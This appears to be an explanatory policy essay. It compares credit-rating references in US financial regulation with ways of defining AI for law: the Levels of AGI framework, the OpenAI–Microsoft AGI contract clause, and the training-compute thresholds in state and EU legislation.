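Most AI rules are too recent to show what happens over decades when a law relies on categories that private companies control, but American financial regulation has a longer record. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied capital rules for brokers to the letter grades that private agencies give to bonds. Other regulators did the same, and after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 Congress told them to stop.

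### From opinions to capital requirements

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. John Moody began publishing ratings of railway bonds in 1909, using letter grades with AAA at the top. Bonds rated BBB minus or higher count as "investment grade" and the rest as speculative. Investors paid for the ratings and could ignore them. In 1936 the federal regulator of national banks gave the grades some legal force by limiting banks' bond purchases to those that "recognized rating manuals" listed as investment grade.

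The SEC's net capital rule is meant to ensure that a broker has enough assets to pay its customers if it fails. When a broker calculates its capital, it must reduce the value of the securities it owns by set percentages, known as haircuts. With a 10 per cent haircut, for example, a $1 million bond counts as $900,000. For the rule's first thirty years the SEC set the haircuts without using ratings.

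*Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's archives, traces how that changed. At least fifty brokers failed between 1968 and 1970, and in 1972 the SEC drafted a stricter rule that did not mention ratings. Firms close to the New York Stock Exchange, which already used ratings in its capital rule, proposed using them during the public consultation. Only thirteen of the 151 letters mentioned the rating agencies, and nine of those recommended relying on them.

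Some SEC staff preferred market prices and had recent reason to distrust ratings. A rating service had graded the Penn Central railway's short-term debt "prime" until three weeks before it went bankrupt in 1970, although the service's analysts knew the railway was in trouble. In September 1973 Lee Pickard, the official leading the work, was still worried about departing from "our traditional concept of never commenting on a security". Two months later the SEC proposed using ratings anyway. Under the final rule of June 1975, the haircut on some securities depended on grades from at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations".

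The SEC did not define these recognised agencies or name them, though a Chicago broker had asked it to. But in March 1976 it sent Lehman Brothers a letter identifying them as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. In its proposed rule *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005), the SEC acknowledged that it had still never defined the term. By then state and federal legislation, foreign regulators and private contracts all used recognised agencies' ratings as benchmarks. The economist Lawrence White (2009) told the Senate that the category had become a barrier to entry, with only three recognised agencies left at the end of 2000. In 2006 Congress passed a law requiring the SEC to publish its criteria.

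This arrangement gave outsiders more power than an ordinary dynamic reference does, because the rating agencies both wrote the criteria for each grade and decided which bonds met them. A downgrade could shrink a broker's capital the same day without any decision by the SEC. In 1976 some members of Congress wanted to let cities appeal to the SEC against downgrades of their debt, but the commission did not want to judge the agencies' opinions, and the proposal failed.

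### The regulatory license

Economists and lawyers used to explain the agencies' success mainly by their reputation. Investors know less about a borrower than the borrower does, so they value the opinion of an outsider with a good record. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, instead emphasized the legal effects of ratings in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) and developed this explanation in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017). Unlike praise from the two American film critics named in the earlier title, a high bond rating could change what the law required or allowed. It could let a bank or broker hold less capital, or let a pension fund buy a bond it would otherwise be barred from buying.

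Partnoy calls this power to unlock legal treatment a "regulatory license". A company that issues a bond wants as many buyers as possible, so it will pay for a rating that makes the bond cheaper for regulated institutions to hold, even if every investor has already worked out the risk of default. Between 1968 and 1970 the agencies, which had earned most of their money from investors, began charging issuers. *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian 2016), a brief from a Treasury research office, quotes a 1995 speech in which Thomas McGuire, a Moody's executive, said issuers were paying for "a license from a government".

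Partnoy further argues that ratings carry little or no information. The agencies reply that lower-rated borrowers default more often. Partnoy answers that anyone who followed market prices and the news could produce grades with the same property. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on Partnoy's claim, because an accurate rating can also secure favorable legal treatment, which gives the agency that sells it some protection if its accuracy declines.

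It is hard to measure how much of a rating's value comes from the law, because the big agencies had legal recognition for decades and investors also read their reports. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found a case that separates a rating's legal value from the information it gives investors. In February 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), which allowed the ratings DBRS had already given to count under the regulations. Investors could already see those ratings, so recognition told them nothing new about any particular borrower.

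Kisgen and Strahan found that after DBRS was recognised, borrowers' bond yields moved in the direction implied by their DBRS ratings relative to their ratings from other recognised agencies. Each notch by which DBRS had rated a borrower above the other agencies, such as A instead of A minus, was associated with a fall of 39 basis points (0.39 percentage points) in the borrower's cost of debt. On $100 million of debt, that would save $390,000 a year.

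The effect came mainly from cases where the DBRS rating was the better one. This fits the legal explanation, because a better rating could relax a restriction on who might hold the bond. If the SEC's approval had simply made investors trust DBRS more, its unfavourable ratings should also have mattered more. The study therefore gives good evidence that legal recognition has financial value. It doesn't show that DBRS inflated its ratings to exploit that value, or how much of the larger agencies' income came from legal recognition.

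### Inflated ratings before the crisis

The most damaging ratings before the crisis were of structured products. In a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a bank pools many debts and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, which protects the ones above it. A rating agency decides how large the top tranche can be and still be rated AAA. The bank wants this tranche to be as large as possible, since investors accept a lower return on AAA debt.

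*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 with the output of the agency's own model. In an earlier version of the study, the AAA tranches were on average 12.1 per cent larger than the model implied. The usual explanations for such adjustments accounted for little of the difference. The adjustments tended to be largest for CDOs for which the model allowed only a small AAA tranche, and CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. This is strong evidence that the agency departed from its own method in the issuers' favour, though it doesn't show that regulation was the reason.

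*The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2017) describes how bank regulators cut the risk weight on AAA and AA tranches from 1 to 0.2 in November 2001. Under a basic capital requirement of 8 per cent, a bank holding $100 of such a tranche then needed $1.60 of capital instead of $8. *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage* (Stanton and Wallace, 2018) reports that yields on highly rated commercial mortgage securities then fell relative to those on corporate bonds, with no comparable drop for lower-rated ones, whose treatment had not changed. According to Soroushian's summary of an earlier version of the paper, rating agencies also upgraded commercial mortgage securities much faster than comparable residential ones whose capital treatment had stayed the same.

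Banks also needed less capital to hold a security if a highly rated insurer guaranteed it. The insurance group AIG reported in 2007 that it had sold $379 billion of credit protection to financial institutions for "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation". When mortgage securities collapsed, the rating agencies downgraded the insurers as well as the securities, so banks lost this protection when they most needed it.

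Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* treats regulation as only one cause of the rating failures. The agencies' models used little or no data from periods of falling house prices and underestimated how often mortgages in different regions would default together. A few large banks issued most structured products, so an agency that refused a high rating could lose a major customer. Conventional corporate bonds had many issuers, each with less bargaining power, and according to Brookings the ratings of these bonds did not fail in the same way.

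Corporate bonds are a serious difficulty for Partnoy's argument. Their ratings unlocked legal benefits too, so the regulatory license alone can't explain why structured products failed so much worse. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard partly answer this in *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (2016). They found that companies first rated Baa, the lowest investment grade, after the SEC's 1975 rule were 19 per cent more likely to fall to speculative grade than companies given that rating before it. This suggests some inflation in ordinary bond ratings as well, although a before-and-after comparison can't fully rule out the effects of economic changes in the 1970s. It is likely that the law increased demand for high ratings on both kinds of product, and that dependence on a few powerful customers and poor models did the most damage where products were hardest to assess.

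### Removing the ratings

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law passed in July 2010. Section 939A told federal regulators to find every reference to credit ratings in their regulations and "modify any such regulations" (quoted in Mollengarden, *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*). Regulators had to substitute other standards of creditworthiness and make them uniform "to the extent feasible". The SEC had asked the public as early as 1994 whether it should drop the references.

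Removing ratings from the rules took much longer than adopting them. A national bank regulator finished its main rules on investment securities in 2012. The SEC (2014) took ratings out of the net capital rule in an amendment effective that July. The SEC's *Removal of References to Credit Ratings From Regulation M* (2023) did the same for that regulation, a set of rules against manipulation during securities offerings, thirteen years after Congress ordered the change.

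Replacing credit ratings was difficult. Soroushian groups the alternatives into written definitions, formulas and assessments by other third parties. A typical definition calls a security investment grade if the issuer has "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments". Such wording can separate acceptable bonds from unacceptable ones, but defining every level of a scale is much harder. Earlier international bank rules put corporate bonds into four risk classes, while the later American rules put them all in one, so a bank got no capital benefit from choosing a safer corporate bond over a riskier one.

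Bank regulators supplied a formula for setting capital requirements on structured products. It uses the risk weights of the underlying debts, the tranche's position and the share of debts at least 90 days overdue. Because it counts missed payments, it raises the capital requirement only after borrowers are in trouble. Banks may also learn to design products around the formula, as issuers did with the rating agencies' models.

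Replacing the rating agencies with other outsiders brought back some of the old problems. State insurance regulators hired the asset managers PIMCO and BlackRock to model mortgage securities, which raised new questions about conflicts of interest. For government debt, bank regulators used the OECD's country risk classifications, although the OECD warns that these do not measure the risk that a government will default. Brookings concluded that regulators should return to using ratings for structured products, provided that an independent body assigned the rating agency at random so issuers couldn't choose a lenient one.

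Section 939A also left many references in place, because it covered federal regulations but not state laws or private investment policies. Partnoy found that even federal statutes still required investment-grade ratings for some highway and water projects. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, increased its reliance on ratings in 2015 and named Moody's, S&P and Fitch as the only agencies it would accept. Partnoy calls this persistence "stickiness", meaning that once many institutions have built their rules around a measure, each finds it hard to abandon.

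From the signing of Dodd-Frank to January 2017, Moody's shares rose by about 355 per cent, against 112 per cent for the main American share index. Partnoy takes the company's success as a sign that the reform failed. The reputation theory would also predict that success, since investors who found ratings useful would keep using them without being told to. The remaining references to ratings make it hard to choose between the two explanations.

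### Judging one's own risks

The analogy with AI is weakest on who does the grading. Issuers pay rating agencies to grade their debt, whereas AI developers mostly grade their own models, even where a law such as California's SB 53 gives the grades legal consequences. An agency may be lenient to win an issuer's next contract, but a rival can publish a different rating of the same bond. A developer that wants to release a model has a more direct interest in the grade, and often nobody else publishes one.

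The rules that replaced ratings are a closer comparison. Under the new definitions, banks judge whether their own holdings qualify, and the boards of money market funds, which hold short-term debt, decide whether a security presents "minimal credit risks". Soroushian warns that firms have a strong incentive to overstate the quality of their assets. Bank supervisors can check a firm's judgement against independent evidence, including market prices and long records of defaults, and can reject it. An official who doubts an AI developer's estimate of catastrophic risk has no comparable price or record to consult.

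## The Levels of AGI framework and the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Several groups of researchers have tried to build a scale that outsiders could use to check a developer's opinion of its own model. The best known is the Levels of AGI, which a team at Google DeepMind published in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The levels are still only terms that researchers use. A different definition of AGI was binding in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and billions of dollars depended on it until the companies rewrote their agreement in April 2026.

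### What the levels measure

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine earlier accounts of AGI, from Alan Turing's imitation game to the claim that the chatbots of 2023 already qualified, and drew six principles from them. A definition should be based on what a system can do, not on whether it thinks or feels as people do. It should cover both the range of tasks a system can handle and how well it performs them. It should require cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should count what a system could do even if nobody has deployed it, because legal or ethical concerns may keep a capable system off the market. The test tasks should resemble real ones that people value, even if artificial ones are easier to score. The definition should also mark stages on the way to AGI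 instead of a single endpoint.

Morris and colleagues modeled their levels of AGI on SAE's driving automation levels, which they wrote had "allowed for clear discussions of policy and progress." They hoped levels of AGI would do the same, and they expected shared definitions to help policymakers and regulators set clear criteria.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
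| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
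| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023; the authors call this artificial superintelligence |

The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. To rate a system's written English, for example, an evaluator would compare it with the writing of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach at least that level on most tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 could write a competent short essay, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging because they did worse at most other tasks, including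 mathematics and factual accuracy.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the framework for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels instead. A system that does every kind of office work but can't learn a new skill has no obvious place in the framework's table. This matters more for a law than for a research paper, because the system's developer might owe duties in one column that it wouldn't owe in the other.

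Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, according to how people and AI share the work:

- Level 0: people do everything.
- Level 1: AI is a tool for routine parts of a task.
- Level 2: AI is a consultant, with a substantial role when a person asks for it.
- Level 3: AI is a collaborator on equal terms.
- Level 4: AI is an expert that leads the work while a person guides it or does parts of it.
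- Level 5: AI is an agent that works alone.

Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users can still choose less. Separating capability from autonomy is useful for thinking about risk, since a very capable system that only answers questions poses different dangers from the same system running a company's accounts unattended. But a law that relied on the autonomy scale could face the problem California had with Tesla, because a developer could claim a lower level by telling customers to supervise the system.

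### What a legislator would have to add

No statute, regulation or official guidance appears to cite the Levels of AGI, but the framework has come up in at least one legislature. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026) records Lord Tarassenko telling the House of Lords that the DeepMind paper had the best definition of superintelligent AI. His remark has no legal effect, and the paper lacks much of the detail a drafter would need to use the definition. Morris and colleagues left that detail out deliberately, because they wanted to clarify what a test of AGI should measure and thought that a wider group should build the test.

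A legislature that wanted to require a licence for any "Competent AGI" would first need a list of tasks to test. Morris and colleagues suggest areas such as language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence and creativity, but they don't think anyone could list every task a general system can do. They propose a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to. A statute that used this benchmark would contain a dynamic reference, so whoever added tasks could change who needed a licence. A fixed list would avoid that problem, but developers could train their models on it.

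The legislature would also have to say who the skilled adults are. For judging a photograph of a rash, they could be dermatologists, all doctors or anyone who has taken a first-aid course, and the 50th percentile is very different in each group. The legislature would then have to decide which tools these people may use. Morris and colleagues leave the choice of tools open, though they note that a self-driving car is sensibly compared with a driver who has modern safety aids.

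Somebody would then have to get access to the model, recruit people for comparison, and run the tests. The framework doesn't assign this job to anyone. If the statute didn't either, the developer would probably end up classifying its own system.

The pass rule might be the hardest part of a legal test to write, because "Levels of AGI" offers more than one. Morris and colleagues define Competent AGI as reaching the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, and they would accept a system that passes the majority of a future benchmark. But they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", which they leave unspecified as an open research question. A model that reached the 50th percentile on 60 per cent of the tasks could qualify under the first wording and fail under the second. Researchers can tolerate this ambiguity for years, but lawyers for a company facing a fine would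 quote whichever wording helped their client.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators come closer to something a government could use. More than fifty experts worked on them for five years. The indicators have a five-level scale for each of nine human abilities, and an OECD expert group rates the most advanced current systems on each scale, whereas the Levels of AGI have no rating body. The indicators are still a beta version and create no legal duties.

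### One correct answer or several

A percentile also depends on how the test scores a model that is usually, but not always, right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested eighteen models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86 per cent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4.

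Small error rates add up quickly under a rule like this. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

Suppose a regulator used these questions to decide whether a model had reached the 50th percentile, and gave the same test to a group of adults. The median adult might score 94 per cent on a single try and 90 per cent under the consistency rule (both figures are invented), since someone who can count the mugs in one picture can usually count them in the next. A model that scored 97 and 86 would beat the median adult on single tries and rate as Competent on this kind of task, but it would fall below the median and rate only as Emerging if the regulator required consistency. If the model's results on other tasks were close to the 50th percentile, the choice of rule could also change its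 overall level.

The framework doesn't specify which rule to use, and parts of it support each. If potential matters more than deployment, a model that can do a task should perhaps get credit for it. But Morris and colleagues denied that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, partly because a model that is "not reliably correct" doesn't perform well enough. They also kept the image generator DALL-E 2 out of the Exceptional level because it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. These judgements favour some kind of consistency requirement, but they don't set how many attempts a regulator should allow or how many failures to accept. The OECD's level descriptions at least cover what a system can do "accurately and consistently".

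Humanity's First Exam would be a poor licensing test in its current form. It includes only questions that at least one of five models got wrong, so it concentrates on weaknesses, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. But the effect of the scoring rule is too large to dismiss. Across the eighteen models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once in several tries and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

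The better rule probably depends on what the law is for. A hospital that wants to rely on a model needs to know how often it fails. If the worry is that a model could help someone design a pathogen, one success in twenty attempts might be too many. A developer might well quote single-try scores to customers while asking the licensing authority to require consistency.

### Later attempts to measure AGI

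Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to supply the missing detail and reduce it to a single score. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of research on mental tests. The score covers ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, hearing and speed, each worth up to 10 per cent of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

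This is closer to a usable legal test because it specifies the tasks and sets the pass mark at 100 per cent. But there is no official examiner. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems themselves and let readers judge whether the grading is reasonable, so a company and a regulator could use the same method and reach different scores. In August 2026 the project's website still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a law relying on published scores would have had none for newer models.

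*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging abilities into a single score lets great strength in one area hide a complete absence of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They note that a system with no long-term memory could score 90 per cent, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. A legal threshold of 100 per cent would prevent such gaps from being hidden, but a developer could then stay below it indefinitely by selling a model that met every criterion except rhythm, which is worth one percentage point.

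The definition also leaves open how independently the system has to work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on judging claims about AGI, points out that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. This would matter in a dispute, since a model might solve any problem a person gives it but do nothing useful without prompting.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own successor to the Levels of AGI framework, written by a team that included three people who had worked on the original. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Under the proposal, evaluators would keep the test questions private, and an independent third party would audit the questions and the results. Each system would get a profile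 showing the percentage of people it outperforms on each faculty.

The new framework fills two of the gaps by describing a comparison group and calling for an outside check. The task list is unfinished. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of the framework, invited the public to help build tests through a hackathon. The framework still has no pass rule. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues don't say that either result would make it AGI.

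The 2026 framework also changed the comparison group, from adults with the relevant skill in the 2023 version to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most people can't program, so a model that writes simple working scripts might beat the median adult in the new sample while doing worse than almost every programmer. If a law had required a licence at "the 50th percentile, as Google DeepMind defines it from time to time", the revision could have brought that model's coding under the law without any legislator voting on it.

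The two DeepMind teams, which share several members, also treat inconsistent answers differently. In March, Burnell and colleagues listed variation between repeated runs as a source of noise that evaluators need to measure. An evaluator could average many runs to get a steadier single-try score. In November, Kelly and colleagues treated the same variation as a weakness of the models, which an average would hide.

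### AGI as a contract term

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. Morris and colleagues place this definition at about their Exceptional level. They like its focus on what systems can do, but object that some intelligent activity has no clear economic value and that a system usually has to be deployed before it can produce economic value.

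The charter is a statement of OpenAI's mission, where a loose definition of AGI does little harm. The company's 2019 partnership with Microsoft gave the term financial consequences. Microsoft invested billions of dollars and received rights to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue. But OpenAI's public description of its structure said that the licence and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology, and that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore end much of what Microsoft had paid for by announcing that it had reached AGI.

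OpenAI presented the clause as a safeguard. Its mission is to make AGI benefit everyone, and a commercial partner with permanent rights to the technology might interfere with that. But the clause also gave OpenAI a financial reason to decide that it had built AGI. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, which would be $4 billion in a year with $20 billion in revenue. Microsoft had an incentive to argue that even very impressive systems were not AGI.

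The two chief executives' public statements fit this pattern. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. A month later Satya Nadella of Microsoft told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were "benchmark hacking", and suggested waiting for the world economy to grow by 10 per cent. Both men may have been sincere. OpenAI also had reasons for caution, since it depended on Microsoft's data centres and declaring AGI early would probably have led to a lawsuit.

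In December 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed in 2023 on a more measurable test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and couldn't plausibly claim to be close. Hendrycks and colleagues object that profit has little to do with general intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions and isn't generally intelligent. The test would also exclude a system that could do every job in a research laboratory but cost more to run than it earned. If the test depended on what a system could earn, rather than what it had earned, the companies would still have had to agree on a forecast.

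In October 2025, while OpenAI was restructuring, it and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI could still start the process, but its board could no longer decide the outcome alone. The revenue share would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, so it would lose less from a declaration than before. Microsoft also held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the restructuring, so as a shareholder it would recover part of anything OpenAI saved.

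A neutral panel was clearly better than letting one party decide, but the companies didn't announce who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. If the panel used the charter's definition, it would face much the same questions as a legislator using the Levels of AGI. It would have to decide which work is economically valuable, which humans to compare the system with and how reliable the system must be, and a mistake could cost one of the companies billions.

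The panel never announced a verdict. On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (quoted in Willison, 2026). Two months later they amended the agreement. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

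The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause was gone, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the revenue share no longer depended on AGI. The clause clearly no longer applies to the payments, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research methods, so the panel may still have some role regarding those methods. A July news report, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), described another revision that ended Microsoft's exclusive access, though the April terms had already done that.

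In April, OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments to Microsoft early by declaring AGI, but it gained a cap on them and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence, but a declaration of AGI can no longer cut off its income from those payments. An accountant can check the dates and the cap without a definition of intelligence. A legislature can't copy this solution so easily, because it has to decide which systems to regulate and can't use a date to do that.

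## Training-compute thresholds as the legal mark of a frontier model

Several legislatures have instead classified AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Training a model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Engineers can estimate the total, known as training compute, without agreeing on what intelligence is. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk.

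"Frontier model" was a loose term before laws defined it by training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, used it for the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The report gave eight examples from March 2025, including OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok-3 and DeepSeek's R1. At least three of the eight would probably not qualify under the legal test that California adopted six months later.

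### The arithmetic

The usual estimate is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

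Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is well above the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26.

The hardware gives a second estimate of training compute. If 16,000 chips each average 400 trillion useful operations a second, this training run takes about 65 days. An official who doubted a company's figure could check it against the company's chip and electricity records.

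For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Two more of the eight examples, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3, come to roughly 3.5 × 10^24 and 6.3 × 10^24. All three fall below even the European threshold, unless their later training was far larger than anyone has suggested.

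### Where the two figures came from

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 brought the threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy. Developers training a model above it had to tell the federal government about their plans and safety tests. The order gave no reason for the figure, which applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the drafters probably wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones.

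Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state bills continued to use its threshold of 10^26 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine schemes for governing frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that most still used the order as their reference point. California's SB 1047 of 2024 combined the threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly on the grounds that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Its successor, SB 53, kept the compute threshold but dropped the cost test. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

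New York and Illinois followed with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's SB 315 was signed on 6 July. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois training-compute threshold matches the one in the revoked order.

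The states left out the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Biden had included it because such models might help someone design a pathogen with far less computing. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train. That would have put it over the order's biological threshold, but it is far below the only threshold the states set.

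The legislature wrote in SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that it wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This is a reason for a high threshold, but it doesn't explain why the exponent should be 26 rather than 25 or 27. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, says the bill drew on SB 1047, the EU's Act and the governor's report, but it offers no calculation connecting 10^26 operations to the catastrophes the bill addresses.

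The EU explained its threshold more fully. A recital to the AI Act calls training compute "a relevant approximation for model capabilities", and in December 2023 the European Commission said that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. None of the leading models already on sale was known to have reached the threshold in Biden's order.

### Which training counts

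Developers keep training a model after the first long run. They may fine-tune it on a narrower set of examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. All three states count this later training toward the total. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model becomes a frontier model during the second stage.

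The laws are less clear about companies that modify another company's model. Suppose a small firm downloads an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with a tiny fraction of that. The result is still a frontier model because the original training run counts. But SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power on the model. The small firm has not, so it seems to fall outside the definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lacks those words, so the firm would have a harder time arguing that it is not a frontier developer there.

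The EU's recital counts more computing, including fine-tuning and the computing used to produce synthetic data, meaning training text generated by another model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

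The European threshold also carries less legal weight than those in the three American states, where a model's status depends only on whether it crosses the line. A provider whose model exceeds the European threshold can try to show that the model's capabilities do not pose systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of business users.

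SB 53 also has a revenue test. A frontier developer with group revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the amendments made to address opponents' concerns. New York and Illinois also use the $500 million figure.

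The legislature wanted this category to cover "well-resourced" developers, but revenue doesn't include money raised from investors. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing could train a model with well over 10^26 operations without having to publish a framework.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Bommasani and colleagues compared possible thresholds by how early a developer can determine the relevant quantity, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two criteria. A developer has to plan a large training run months ahead, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will use before it has a model to test. Applying the Levels of AGI would require a finished model, a list of tasks and a group of skilled adults for comparison.

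The threshold also excludes small firms, at least for now. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (both round figures), 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^25 about $14 million. A university laboratory is therefore unlikely to cross California's 10^26 threshold by accident. But this protection weakens as chips improve. If computing became four times cheaper, the 10^26 run would cost about $35 million.

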